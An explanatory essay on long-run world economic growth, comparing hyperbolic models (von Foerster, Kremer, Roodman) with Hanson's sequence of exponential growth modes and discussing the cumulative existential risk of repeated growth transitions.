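# Accelerating growth in human history and the cumulative risk of successive transitions

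## Growth rates, doubling times and repeated risks

The world economy has grown for at least twelve thousand years, and its growth has sped up. Early doublings of the world's output probably took millennia, whereas output today doubles in little more than twenty years. The economist David Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, counts at least two marked accelerations in the last 10,000 years, including the agricultural and industrial revolutions, which hardly anyone foresaw. Since the growth rate has jumped before, it may jump again, but it may also drop, or output may shrink.

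Most economists who look ahead to 2100 do not expect growth to jump. In the usual forecast, as Roodman describes it, population growth slows, poorer countries finish catching up with richer ones, and the world economy settles at 2.5 per cent growth a year or less. He compares that forecast with the longer historical record because it rests mainly on the last two centuries, which look unusual in a longer view.

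A further acceleration would affect more than incomes. Industrial society produced nuclear weapons as well as higher living standards, and Roodman names nuclear winter, engineered pandemics and climate change among the man-made shocks that could set humanity far back. He considers artificial intelligence the leading candidate for the next acceleration and thinks it could do both major good and major harm. If every large acceleration carries some chance of ruin, the cumulative risk rises with each one.

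### Gross world product, doubling time and transition

Gross world product (GWP) is the total value of the goods and services the world produces in a year. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), the economist Robin Hanson prefers GWP to population because it reflects population, technology and capital together. For most of history the choice made little difference, since new productive abilities mainly fed more people at the same low standard of living. In the last century or so, wealth has risen faster than population, so population no longer tracks productive ability.

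Comparing output across millennia requires a constant unit. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, a plain-language companion to his paper, Roodman (2020) uses 1990 dollars, adjusted for price differences between countries. He puts world output at $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE, based on 4 million people with a subsistence income of $400 a year, and at $73.6 trillion in 2019. The early figure is a rough reconstruction, but even a large error in it would be small compared with the gap between the two.

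The doubling time is how long a quantity takes to double at its current growth rate. It is roughly 70 divided by the growth rate in per cent. In its April *World Economic Outlook* (2026), the International Monetary Fund projected that the world economy would grow by 3.1 per cent in 2026. It lowered the figure to 3.0 per cent in July, according to the Australian Industry Group (2026), an employers' association. At either rate, output would double in about 23 years.

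Doubling times also show the acceleration. On Roodman's figures, GWP rose about 46,000-fold between 10,000 BCE and 2019, or about fifteen and a half doublings. If these had been evenly spaced, each would have taken roughly 780 years, but the last one took only 19 years, from 2000 to 2019.

A transition is a change to a much higher growth rate across the entire world economy, comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. In one of Hanson's fits to the record, output doubled about every 224,000 years while people lived by hunting and gathering, and about every 909 years once farming dominated, so growth became nearly 250 times faster. Japan's rapid expansion after the Second World War does not qualify, because one country was catching up with others and then slowed down. A new technology does not qualify merely because it spreads quickly. Hanson points out that parts of an economy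 often grow much faster than the whole, but almost always slow down when they are limited by the size of the rest of the economy.

### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate. Let y be the size of the economy and y' the amount it gains per unit of time. Then

y' = sy

where s is the growth rate. The solution is y = y0·e^(st), with y0 the size at the start and t the time elapsed, and the doubling time is ln 2 / s, or about 0.69 / s. Size does not appear in that last expression. At a constant 1 per cent, a village economy and a planetary one both take about 70 years to double, and the next doubling takes 70 years again.

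This kind of growth doesn't require contact between the things that grow. If two separate populations each grow by 1 per cent a year, their total also grows by 1 per cent a year. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, questioned whether human populations grow this way, and contrasted people with other species. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, so a larger population grows more slowly. People communicate and form coalitions, and a larger coalition may cope with nature better than a small one. In that case the growth rate would rise with population size.

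In Roodman's notation, their equation is

y' = s·y^(1+B)

Dividing both sides by y gives the percentage growth rate, which is s·y^B. The exponent B, called the scale effect, is the percentage by which the growth rate rises when size rises by one per cent. Suppose B is 0.5 and an economy is growing at 2.00 per cent. If the economy becomes one per cent larger, its growth rate rises by half a per cent, from 2.00 to 2.01 per cent. When B is zero, the growth rate does not depend on size, and the equation becomes the exponential one. Any positive B gives hyperbolic growth. Growth is "strictly hyperbolic" when B = 1, so that an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. Roodman's preferred estimate of B for GWP is 0.55.

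Small as the change to the equation looks, it alters the long run completely. The easiest way to see why is to follow the quantity y^(−B), which shrinks as y grows. Its rate of change is −B·y^(−B−1)·y'. Putting s·y^(1+B) in place of y' cancels every power of y and leaves −sB, a constant. So y^(−B) falls along a straight line from its starting value y0^(−B), and the solution is

y = (y0^(−B) − sBt)^(−1/B)

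A falling straight line reaches zero, and it does so at the time

t = y0^(−B) / (sB)

But y^(−B) can be zero only if y is infinite. That date, when a hyperbolic curve taken literally reaches infinity, is called the finite-time singularity. Since the initial growth rate is s·y0^B, the time to the singularity can also be written as 1/(B × initial growth rate).

An economy of size 1 that starts out growing at 1 per cent a year, with B = 1, reaches the singularity after 1 / (1 × 0.01) = 100 years. Its size and growth rate both double in the first 50 years, so the next doubling takes 25 years and the one after that 12.5.

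| Year | Size, hyperbolic (B = 1) | Growth rate, hyperbolic | Size at a constant 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1% | 1 |
| 50 | 2 | 2% | 1.65 |
| 75 | 4 | 4% | 2.12 |
| 87.5 | 8 | 8% | 2.40 |
| 93.75 | 16 | 16% | 2.55 |
| 100 | infinite | infinite | 2.72 |

The two economies are hard to tell apart for the first few decades, and after half a century they differ by about a fifth. Nearly all the divergence comes at the end. The hyperbolic economy's growth passes 30 per cent a year, economists' usual threshold for explosive growth, only in year 97.

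The doublings fit into a finite time because each takes a fixed share of the time that remains. Von Foerster and his colleagues derived this property and noted its sharp contrast with exponential growth, in which the doubling time is constant. The share is one half when B = 1 and about 29 per cent when B = 0.5. A weaker scale effect delays the singularity but does not prevent it. An economy that starts at 1 per cent growth reaches it after 100 years when B = 1 and after 200 years when B = 0.5.

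However, growth can accelerate forever without reaching a singularity. Roodman cites a 1988 model by the demographer Ronald Lee in which population and technology raise each other's growth. Its solutions are double exponentials, curves whose growth rate itself grows exponentially but whose value stays finite at every date. Evidence that growth has accelerated therefore does not by itself support the hyperbolic equation.

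### What a singularity means

"Singularity" is a purely mathematical term here. No economy can produce an infinite quantity of anything, so a model that forecasts infinite output is wrong somewhere. It is still unclear where the model fails and how much of its forecast would hold once the error is corrected.

Von Foerster and his colleagues applied their equation to world population and calculated a singularity on Friday, 13 November 2026, a date that Roodman takes as a sign that they were not entirely serious. The equation described some two thousand years of data well but failed within a decade of its publication, because birth rates fell for reasons it did not include. The population growth rate peaked at 2.1 per cent in 1968 and had halved by the time Roodman wrote.

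Roodman follows Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who argued in 2001 that a singularity marks the limit of the conditions under which a model is accurate. Some factor that the modeller could safely ignore at ordinary growth rates becomes decisive at extreme ones. Time lags are an obvious candidate, because the hyperbolic equation assumes that each gain in output feeds instantly into further gains. That assumption may introduce little error when output grows by 1 per cent a year but a great deal when it grows by 1 per cent an hour. Including the lags removes the infinity, although output could still become enormous.

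Natural resources are a more serious omission. In one of Roodman's simulations, economic activity depletes a slowly renewing stock of resources. Output takes off much as before, the resource stock plunges, and output follows it down to zero. He does not offer this as a forecast, since the simulated people never change their behaviour in response to events. It does show that a model can reproduce accelerating growth without predicting that growth will continue forever. A singularity date is therefore best read as a date by which the equation must have stopped describing the world. We can't know from the equation alone whether growth will by then have levelled off, settled at some much higher rate or collapsed.

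### Existential catastrophe

Even a terrible collapse of output would not necessarily end human prospects. The term "existential risk", for the worst cases, goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which defines it as a risk where an adverse outcome would either annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Bostrom distinguished these risks from "endurable" ones, from which humanity could eventually recover, such as a world war fought with conventional weapons or a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade. He added that "endurable" does not mean acceptable.

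An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a similarly complete and permanent loss of humanity's prospects. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Hilary Greaves (2023) explains why extinction alone makes a poor definition. Humanity will eventually die out anyway, if only because the universe will run down, so only premature extinction can count as a catastrophe. Some futures in which people survive would also be about as bad. A nuclear war or a pandemic might leave a small population at subsistence level that never rebuilds an advanced civilisation. An oppressive regime might use new technology to take permanent control of the world. Extreme climate change might permanently reduce the number of people the Earth can support.

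Greaves acknowledges a problem with requiring an existential catastrophe to be permanent. Someone living through the first years of a global dictatorship could not be certain that it would last, and so could not be certain that an existential catastrophe had occurred. She therefore considers definitions based on how much an event reduces the expected value of the future. This matters for estimating the chance of survival because extinction has a fairly clear boundary, while other existential catastrophes do not. Two people may report different probabilities of existential catastrophe simply because one counts more outcomes than the other.

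### Repeated risk

If five transitions lie ahead and each carries a 10 per cent risk of existential catastrophe, the chance of surviving all five is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent.

The remaining 41 per cent is the cumulative risk, the probability that at least one catastrophe occurs over the whole series. Adding the five risks of 10 per cent would give 50 per cent, which is too high because humanity faces each later transition only if it has survived the earlier ones. Many people would accept a 10 per cent risk once, but taking it five times brings the chance of catastrophe close to even. The 10 per cent is an illustration, not anyone's estimate, and the calculation leaves out any danger that builds up in the years between transitions.

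Whether growth will accelerate again and whether humanity would survive the acceleration are separate questions. Economic history and growth theory can help estimate how likely another transition is, but we could not infer its danger from the value of B. Someone could expect a new transition and think it almost harmless, or expect growth to slow gradually to 2.5 per cent and still fear a nuclear war, which could happen without any acceleration.

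Cumulative risk depends on how many transitions lie ahead, and that count depends on the shape of growth. If there are none, this source of risk disappears. If each carries a 10 per cent risk, one transition leaves a 90 per cent chance of survival and ten leave about 35 per cent. Transitions are straightforward to count if history consists of long periods of steady growth with jumps in between. A smooth hyperbolic curve has no jumps, so counting requires a decision about how large a rise in the growth rate makes a transition. In the worked example above, growth is ten times its initial rate by year 90, a hundred times by year 99 and a thousand times by the last weeks of year 100. The curve contains infinitely many such tenfold steps, so any finite count depends on where the real economy departs from it.

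## The view that history is one continuous acceleration

Histories of the economy usually treat farming and industry as two great breaks, but some researchers think a single equation can describe the whole record without them. In their view, growth was speeding up both before and after farming began because a larger human population or economy grows faster than a smaller one.

Roodman illustrates the idea with a graph of GWP since 10,000 BCE. Both axes are logarithmic. Every tenfold rise in output takes up the same vertical distance. The horizontal axis shows the years left until 2047, so the stretch from 10,000 to 1,000 years before that date is as wide as the stretch from 1,000 to 100. Hyperbolic growth appears as a straight line on these axes, and the data lie close to one. The agricultural and industrial revolutions appear as small deviations from the line.

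*Changing the Direction of the Economic and Demographic Research* (2017) draws a similar conclusion from the reciprocal of world output (one divided by GWP), which falls along a straight line when growth is strictly hyperbolic. It rejects the "unified growth theory" of the economist Oded Galor, which divides history into a stagnant regime, a short intermediate one and a regime of sustained growth. It finds no early stagnation, and slower rather than faster growth in recent times.

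Straight lines on special axes are weak evidence by themselves. Roodman took 2047 from his own fit to the same data, which helps to straighten the line. The case for a single process also needs an explanation of why growth should rise with size, and tests it could have failed.

### Interacting people

Von Foerster and his colleagues, electrical engineers at the University of Illinois, began with a population that has unlimited food and whose members do not harm each other. Such a population grows exponentially because its growth depends only on the fertility and mortality of individuals. Biologists who want more realism usually let the growth rate fall as the population rises, which gives an S-shaped curve that levels off.

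The engineers thought this correction went in the wrong direction for humans, who can form coalitions. In their game-theoretic terms, competing animals play a game with many players, in which one player's gain is nearly always another's loss, while a population that communicates well enough resembles a single player whose opponent is nature. They cited the growth of cities and of mass communication as signs that people behave like a single player, and assumed that the growth rate rises as some power of population.

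To estimate the power, they searched the literature and found 24 figures for world population between the time of Christ and 1958, then discarded any that seemed to be copied from another source. The best fit was

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. The denominator reaches zero 87 per cent of the way through 2026, which is 13 November, with a margin of five and a half years either way. An exponent of 0.99 corresponds to a scale effect B of 1/0.99, or about 1.01, so the fitted growth is almost exactly strictly hyperbolic.

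The curve typically differed from the figures they kept by about 7 per cent. It fits later estimates well for recent centuries but poorly for antiquity. It gives about 1.5 billion people in 1900, when the true figure was about 1.6 billion, but only 95 million in the year 1, compared with the 170 million that economists have since used.

It is more impressive that the date could have been estimated so early. The engineers calculated that Charlemagne could have used the equation and the evidence of his own time to predict the singularity to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. If the process had changed along the way, the estimates should have drifted. Run backwards, the equation gives about 200,000 people a million years ago, which is at least conceivable. But it also puts the first human 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed, so it must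 fail in the distant past as well as in the future.

The engineers used their result to argue for roughly halving the birth rate through birth control. The coalition hypothesis may still describe the centuries before birth rates fell and population stopped following the curve, but it doesn't explain what the coalition does to grow faster.

### Kremer's model of people and ideas

In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer offered an explanation for the acceleration that combined two older ideas. Thomas Malthus had held that the available technology limits population, and Simon Kuznets and Julian Simon had argued that a larger population contains more potential inventors.

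Let P be population, A the level of technology and Y total output. Kremer holds the amount of land fixed and writes

Y = A·P^α

where α is less than one, because each additional worker on the same land adds less than the one before. Dividing by P gives income per person, A·P^(α−1), which falls as the population grows.

The Malthusian assumption comes next. Above some level of income m, population rises, and below it population shrinks. In the simple version of the model this adjustment happens at once, so income always equals m and population is as large as technology allows:

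P = (A/m)^(1/(1−α))

Kremer suggests that landowners' share of output, 1 − α, might be about one third. The exponent is then 3, so a 1 per cent improvement in technology supports about 3 per cent more people at an unchanged income. The unchanged income matches the historical record. Jones (1999) writes in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* that the average standard of living seems to have risen very little for thousands of years, even though technology improved and population grew a great deal.

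The remaining assumption concerns ideas. A plough serves one farmer at a time, but any number of farmers can use the design of a plough, and inventing it costs the same however many do. Economists call such goods nonrival. If each person has the same chance of inventing something useful, a population twice as large produces twice as many inventions, and everyone can use all of them. Technology then grows at the rate

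A'/A = gP

where g measures how inventive each person is. The Malthusian equation implies that population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology. Putting the two together gives

P'/P = gP/(1−α)

The growth rate of population is proportional to population itself, which is strictly hyperbolic growth.

The acceleration comes from the feedback between population and technology, so it requires both assumptions. If technology improved at a constant rate regardless of population, the Malthusian step would produce only exponential population growth. If population stayed the same however much technology improved, the number of inventors would never rise, and technology would grow only exponentially.

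The model applies to all the people among whom ideas can spread, so it does not imply that populous countries get rich. Kremer's example is Belgium, which had fewer people than Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) but could use technology invented anywhere. Its skills and institutions made it richer. For the same reason, the low research output of poor, crowded countries does not refute the model. In his account, population grew because technology had improved, so income and each person's inventiveness held roughly steady while the number of inventors rose.

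A more serious doubt is whether ideas arrive in proportion to the existing level of technology. The economist Charles Jones pointed out that productivity growth stayed flat or fell in the decades after the Second World War, while population rose. Perhaps each invention adds a fixed amount to technology, which makes a smaller percentage difference as technology advances. Kremer found that in this case the population growth rate would rise with P^α instead of P. With α at two thirds, B falls from 1 to about 0.67. Growth still accelerates hyperbolically, though less sharply, so the argument doesn't depend on ideas arriving in proportion to technology.

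Kremer also considered an alternative in which existing technology alone drives technological growth. To match the population record, a doubling of technology would have to make its growth rate eight times higher. Technology roughly doubled after the war without any such increase in its growth rate. This feedback could have been strong until recently and then weakened, but Kremer found that less plausible because systematic science should have made one discovery more likely to lead to the next.

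### The test against population data

Kremer's main data set runs from a million years ago to 1990, and a few rows show the pattern. Each growth rate is the yearly average from one estimate in his series to the next.

| Year | Population (millions) | Growth rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 4 | 0.0045% |
| 1 CE | 170 | 0.056% |
| 1650 | 545 | 0.23% |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% |
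| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8% |

Between 10,000 BCE and 1960, population rose about 750-fold and its growth rate about 450-fold. The two increases are close to proportional for a comparison over twelve thousand years. Under exponential growth, the growth rate (last column) would have stayed constant.

When Kremer regressed population growth on population, each additional billion people was associated with annual growth about half a percentage point higher. The fitted line passed close to zero, as it should if growth is proportional to population. He obtained nearly the same slope using only the data since 200 BCE, so the guesses about prehistory did not drive the result. But with eleven evenly spaced observations, the slope doubled to 1.1 points per billion. The data therefore support a positive relationship more firmly than any particular estimate of its size.

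Kremer also let the exponent B vary. Roodman reports that Kremer's estimate for data up to 1960 was 1.22, with a standard error of 0.11. (The standard error measures statistical uncertainty; the true value should usually lie within two standard errors of the estimate.) Another of Kremer's regressions gave 1.03. Both values are close to the 1.01 that follows from von Foerster's curve, but they come from overlapping data, so they provide little independent confirmation.

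Kremer offered an explanation for why the last row of the table does not fit. Population cannot adjust to technology at once because people can only have children so fast. As technological progress speeds up, population falls behind and income per person begins to rise. At low incomes, extra income lets more children survive, but at high incomes parents have fewer children, partly because their time has become more valuable and partly because education costs more. Without assuming famine or environmental collapse, the model thus produces a demographic transition, the fall in birth rates that came with rising incomes and slowed population growth.

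This extension preserves the account of the past, but half of the feedback loop breaks once births no longer follow output. If technology also becomes harder to improve as it advances, Kremer's equations lead to steady growth at a rate that depends on how fast population grows. Someone can therefore accept his explanation of ten thousand years of acceleration and still expect the acceleration to end.

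### Regions that lost contact

Many things besides world population have risen over time, so a single series cannot show that population caused the acceleration. Kremer looked for isolated populations to compare. Rising seas at the end of the last Ice Age had separated groups of people between whom inventions could previously spread. Discover's *Ten Thousand Years of Solitude* describes how Australia and the Americas developed for thousands of years in partial isolation from Eurasia, and identifies Tasmania and Flinders Island, off Australia's southern coast, as the most dramatic cases.

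If the model is right, the regions with the most people at the time of separation should have advanced fastest. Kremer estimated initial population from land area, assuming that all regions began with similar technology and so similar population densities. He found the predicted order. Athenarium's *The population-technology dynamic* quotes the conclusion that societies with larger initial populations reached higher levels of technology and denser populations. A theory in which technology improves independently of population would not predict this ranking.

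The comparison is valuable because it does not rely on the shape of one curve. However, only a handful of regions lost contact so completely, and they differed in more than size. A large continent also has more kinds of crops, animals and climates, any of which might have helped its inhabitants.

Societies can also lose technology, as Tasmania's did. According to Crenson, in *Scientists can't decide if shoulders of giants were broader*, Tasmanians made bone tools, boomerangs, nets and warm clothing 8,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived a few centuries ago, the islanders had no bone tools, sewn clothes or seaworthy vessels. Anthropologists still disagree about why. Kremer's simple equation predicts slow progress in a small population but never decline, because gP cannot be negative. To allow for decline, the model needs a term for the loss of knowledge. If a society loses skills at a steady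 rate and gains them in proportion to its population, then below a certain population it loses them faster than it gains them.

### Adding loss and chance

Roodman's model has such a term, and it also allows for accidents. He applied it to GWP instead of population because he considers output a better indicator of the capacity to innovate.

He also had a technical objection to earlier work. Kremer predicted each growth rate from the previous population level and treated the remainder as random error. But when growth depends on size, a random event also affects growth in later periods. A plague that shrinks the economy slows its later growth, and an early invention has the opposite effect. Errors that accumulate over a thousand years therefore follow a different pattern from errors over a decade, and the intervals between observations in the historical record range from a year to many millennia.

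Roodman's answer was to let chance operate continuously. His equation is

dY = (s·Y^(1+B) + δY)·dt + σ·√(Y·Y^(1+B))·dW

Here Y is GWP and dY is its change during an instant dt. The first term is the hyperbolic growth described earlier, which he interprets as people reinvesting part of what they produce in whatever raises future production. The second term, where δ is negative, is depreciation, as tools wear out, workers die and societies forget skills. In the last term, dW is a random shock, equally likely to push output up or down, and σ sets the size of the shocks.

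Roodman chose the form of the shock term so that he could solve the equation exactly. Without shocks or depreciation, Y^(−B) falls along a straight line and the singularity comes when it reaches zero. Adding them makes Y^(−B) move randomly towards or away from zero, following a process that mathematicians had already analysed and that economists use in finance. This let him calculate the probability of any level of output at any date. The drawback is that the same number B governs both the acceleration and the size of the shocks, and he accepts that this may misstate how random history has been.

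Random shocks change the results most when the economy is small. Without shocks, an economy that starts above a certain size outgrows its losses and eventually explodes, while one that starts below that size decays. Shocks can push an economy across this threshold in either direction. When Roodman ran twenty simulated histories from the same starting point in 10,000 BCE, one exploded by 3000 BCE and others had not exploded by 5000 CE. He imagines that in the early case someone invented the wheel a thousand years sooner and the gains compounded.

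Chance plays an even larger role when the data go back a million years. That series starts with output of about $50 million, below the estimated threshold of $77 million. In the fitted model, such an economy has a 97.8 per cent chance of never taking off, and only one of 99 simulated histories took off. Roodman suggests that humanity may have been very lucky, and that only the lucky cases contain anyone to study the record. Alternatively, the model may leave out too much, which he thinks is certainly true to some degree. Language appeared 40,000 to 50,000 years ago and allowed ideas to spread in a new way, so there is little reason to expect the model's constants to be the same before and after it.

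For that reason he prefers to start in 10,000 BCE. He also prefers to use one observation per decade after 1950 rather than one per year, because yearly figures include booms and recessions that soon reverse and could hide the long-run trend.

### The estimates of 2020

Roodman dated his manuscript June 2020 and used data up to 2019. His model generated the explosion years below from the 2019 level of each series, so they are not current forecasts. Half of the simulated futures reach infinity before the median year.

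| Series and period | Post-1950 data | B (standard error) | Median explosion year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GWP from 10,000 BCE (preferred) | every ten years | 0.55 (0.05) | 2047 |
| GWP from 10,000 BCE | yearly | 0.43 (0.04) | 2073 |
| GWP from 1 million BCE | every ten years | 0.63 (0.04) | 2041 |
| GWP from 1 million BCE | yearly | 0.52 (0.03) | 2060 |
| World population from 10,000 BCE | every ten years | 0.56 (0.07) | 2175 |

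All five estimates of B lie many standard errors above zero, and the tests reject constant exponential growth in every case. When Roodman raised and lowered the ancient output figures by large margins, the preferred date stayed between 2043 and 2050. The finding that growth accelerates is therefore robust, at least within this family of models, but the dates are less so. Using yearly instead of ten-yearly figures after 1950 shifts the median date by 19 to 26 years.

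In Roodman's model, population explodes much later than GWP, presumably because the model has to fit the fall in birth rates. His estimate of B for population is also only about half of Kremer's. Kremer and Roodman used different statistical methods, and Roodman's data include three more decades of slowing population growth. They agree that growth has accelerated with size but disagree about how strongly.

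Roodman had hoped that shocks would make the singularity avoidable. The forecast would be easier to believe if only some simulated futures exploded. In the preferred fit, however, the chance that an economy starting from the 2019 level never explodes is about 1 in 10⁶⁹. This figure assumes that the fitted equation is right, and the chance that it is wrong is far greater than 1 in 10⁶⁹.

Some simple arithmetic, which ignores shocks and depreciation, shows where such early dates come from. When B is 0.55, each doubling of the economy raises its growth rate by a factor of 2^0.55, or 1.46, so the next doubling takes only 68 per cent as long. GWP last doubled between 2000 and 2019, in 19 years. The next doubling would take 13 years, the one after it about 9 and the one after that 6. All the remaining doublings together would take

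19 × 0.683 / (1 − 0.683) ≈ 41 years

which puts the singularity in about 2060.

Roodman's median comes 13 years sooner because his model uses the size of the economy rather than its recent growth. His estimates of s and B imply that an economy as large as the world's in 2019 should grow by about 7 per cent a year, but it actually grew by about 3 per cent. The preferred date therefore assumes both that the old pattern continues and that the economy returns at once to a curve it had already fallen well below.

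### Why steady growth needs explaining

Most people would reject a growth curve that ends in infinity. Roodman argues that the familiar picture of steady growth also has a problem, because economists have mostly assumed it instead of deriving it.

In the standard growth model that Robert Solow and Trevor Swan developed in the 1950s, an economy produces output from labour, capital and technology. Labour and technology are exogenous, which means their growth is set outside the model, in this case at constant rates. Capital is endogenous because it depends on how much output people invest. Adding capital alone brings diminishing returns, so capital cannot keep growing faster than labour and technology combined, and the economy settles to a constant growth rate.

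Solow left the source of technological progress for later research, and his model suited the fairly steady growth of industrial countries. Taken literally, though, it implies that a society's wealth has no effect on how fast its technology improves. That seems wrong over thousands of years, because rich societies spend more on research, keep more people alive and educate them for longer.

Roodman gives a simple example of what happens when output is reinvested in every input. An economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, which together produce one unit of output. Over a generation, reinvestment adds one unit to each input. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. In the next generation, reinvestment adds four units to each input. Every input triples from 2 to 6, so output rises ninefold to 36. If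 technology had stayed at one unit, output would have grown from 1 to 2 to 4, which is ordinary exponential growth.

Roodman then finds that when all inputs to a model of this kind are endogenous, a constant positive growth rate is essentially impossible, except for special values of the constants that he regards as unrealistic. The economy either explodes or dwindles at the rate at which its inputs depreciate. A no-growth state exists in principle, but a small push in either direction moves the economy away from it. In one pair of simulations, he changed the initial stocks of capital, skills and technology by about a third of one per cent. One economy stagnated for a long time and then exploded, and the other never escaped poverty.

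Diminishing returns to research do not easily prevent this acceleration. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues have found that the United States needs ever more research to keep productivity growing at the same rate. Adapting their method to his own model, Roodman calculates that a 1 per cent advance in technology makes each dollar of research spending about 3 per cent less productive. In his simulated economy, the loss would have to reach 9 per cent to remove the tendency to explode. Growth can still accelerate when research becomes much harder, because a larger economy has much more to spend on it.

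That calculation relies on Roodman's assumption that output produces ideas directly, whereas in Kremer's model ideas come from people. If money can always be turned into more research, falling birth rates slow the feedback loop but don't stop it. But if ideas depend on the number of researchers, and only so many people can do research, extra spending eventually raises salaries without producing many more ideas. The two cases are hard to distinguish in long-run data because output and population rose almost together until the last two centuries.

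The strongest evidence against the explosive models is the steady growth of rich countries. In the United States, output per person has grown an average of 1.7 per cent a year since 1820, with no sustained acceleration. Charles Jones has proposed that steady population growth is the most plausible source of steady economic growth. Roodman replies that population growth in the United States fell from 2.9 per cent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 per cent in the 2010s. Without a simple theory of why economic growth has been so steady, he finds it hard to rule out that the past two centuries are a temporary departure from the longer pattern, or a step on the way to slower growth.

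### What Roodman takes from infinity

Roodman adds that output cannot become infinite because the energy that reaches the Earth's surface from the sun and the planet's interior limits what an economy on Earth can produce. He treats his model as an "outside view", a term from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky for a forecast based on how similar cases have turned out rather than on the details of the case at hand. Economists' usual forecast for this century is an inside view. Kahneman and Tversky found that people predict better when they use both, and Roodman doesn't argue that the outside view should override the inside view.

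If the long-run pattern continues, he expects another economic explosion, large but finite. His weaker, more general conclusion is that the human economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest. It could explode, but it could also collapse, as it does in his simulation of resource depletion. Even this conclusion rests on simplifications. For example, his simulated societies invest a fixed share of their output in each input whatever happens. He considers this assumption fairly harmless in a model that stabilizes, but much more doubtful in one that runs away.

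## The view that history is a sequence of growth modes

On Roodman's graph, the agricultural and industrial revolutions are slight wobbles around one accelerating curve. Hanson sees them as transitions between a few growth modes, long periods when the economy grew at a roughly constant rate. He thinks these modes cover nearly all of human economic history, and that growth sped up only during the comparatively short transitions.

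This view fits the period with the best data. In *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), an article for IEEE Spectrum, Hanson notes that world output grew fairly steadily from 1950 to 2003. Technology changed enormously in those years, but no single invention changed the growth rate much. Economists routinely describe such periods with exponential curves, and Hanson asked whether a handful of them could describe all economic growth since the first humans.

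### Two million years of output

Roodman credits Hanson as the first to model output rather than population over such a span. Most of Hanson's numbers came from the economic historian Brad De Long, who inferred early output from population by assuming that income per person had long stayed close to subsistence. Hanson expresses output as the number of people it could support at subsistence level.

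The series has 54 data points, very few of them prehistoric. De Long's figures for before 10,000 BCE relied on forty-year-old speculations from a single source, so Hanson replaced them with two newer estimates: about 10,000 people around 2 million BCE and half a million around 750,000 BCE. To grow from 10,000 people to the 4 million of 10,000 BCE, the population had to double about every 230,000 years on average.

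The genetic research behind the new estimates could not rule out exponential growth over those two million years, but it did not establish it either, and many other curves would fit the three data points. The constant growth rate is therefore largely an assumption for more than 99 per cent of the period.

### Adding exponential curves

Hanson's first model is a plain sum:

GWP = c₁·2^(t/T₁) + c₂·2^(t/T₂) + …

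Each term is a growth mode with its own doubling time T, and c sets its size at the starting date. A fast-growing term can begin so small that it makes no visible difference for millennia. Once it overtakes the slower terms, total output grows at its rate.

The four-term sum had an average error of 1.8 per cent, while the best hyperbolic curve had an error of 10 per cent and reached infinity in 2004. But the sum was bound to have an advantage, because it has eight adjustable numbers and a hyperbolic curve has at most three.

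| Mode in the sum | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Speed-up over previous term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 230,000 years | 2 million BCE | |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BCE | about 270 times |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | about 15 times |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | about 4 times |

Hanson had trouble interpreting the mode with the 58-year doubling time. It seemed to be there only because growth rose more gradually after 1700 than a sum of two terms allows. A fit with three terms was visibly much worse.

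Roodman points out that the sum also has the odd implication that the growth processes behind every later revolution were already present in our ape-like ancestors, but too small to notice. If the industrial term doubled every 15 years and became the largest in 1903, then in 4700 BCE it was more than 10¹³² times smaller than in 1903, far less than one person's output. The equation can describe when industry took over, but the early part of the industrial term cannot correspond to any real industry.

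### Why industry arrived more gradually than farming

To do without the unnamed mode, Hanson changed the way the terms combine. He borrowed a formula that economists use to describe how easily one input can replace another, known as constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

GWP = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x is the old mode, y is the new one, and the power a controls how abrupt the transition is. When a = 1, the formula gives the sum of x and y. As a grows, the result approaches whichever of x and y is larger, so the economy switches abruptly from one growth rate to the other. As a falls towards zero, the transition becomes slower.

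The growth rate shows why. Differentiating the formula gives a weighted average of the growth rates of the two modes, in which the new mode has the weight

y^a / (x^a + y^a)

For this weight to rise from 10 to 90 per cent, y^a must grow 81-fold relative to x^a. If a is 2.4, Hanson's estimate for farming, y must grow about sixfold relative to x, which takes less than three doublings. If a is 0.094, his estimate for industry, it takes about 67 doublings. The farming transition lasted roughly 2,400 years and the industrial one 430, but the farming transition was sharper because it took far fewer doublings.

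Hanson interprets the powers economically. Foraging and farming competed for the same land and labour, so farming largely replaced foraging. Farming and industry complemented each other, because better farming released workers for industry and industrial technology improved farming.

The CES model has three modes and the same number of adjustable values as the four-term sum. Its average error is 1.7 per cent. The table converts Hanson's figures, which he gives as numbers of doublings, into multiples.

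| Mode in the CES fit | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Speed-up over previous mode | Growth in GWP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE | about 150 times | about 480-fold |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | about 250 times | about 190-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | about 145 times | more than 590-fold |

The last column compares GWP at the end of a mode's period with what the earlier modes alone would have produced. The speed-up for foraging is measured against the growth of animal brains, which Hanson treats as the growth mode before humans. He estimates from fossils that the largest animal brains doubled in size every 34 million years over the last 550 million years.

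The programmer Hal Finney (2000), in *Re: Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, asked whether agriculture could really have outweighed industry until about 2020, as the model implied, and doubted that industry could sustain the model's doubling time of 6.3 years. Hanson (2000), replying under the same title, promised to look into the first question. On the second, he explained that the world was still in the middle of the transition, when growth is only half as fast as it will eventually be, so the observed doubling time of about 15 years was consistent with the model.

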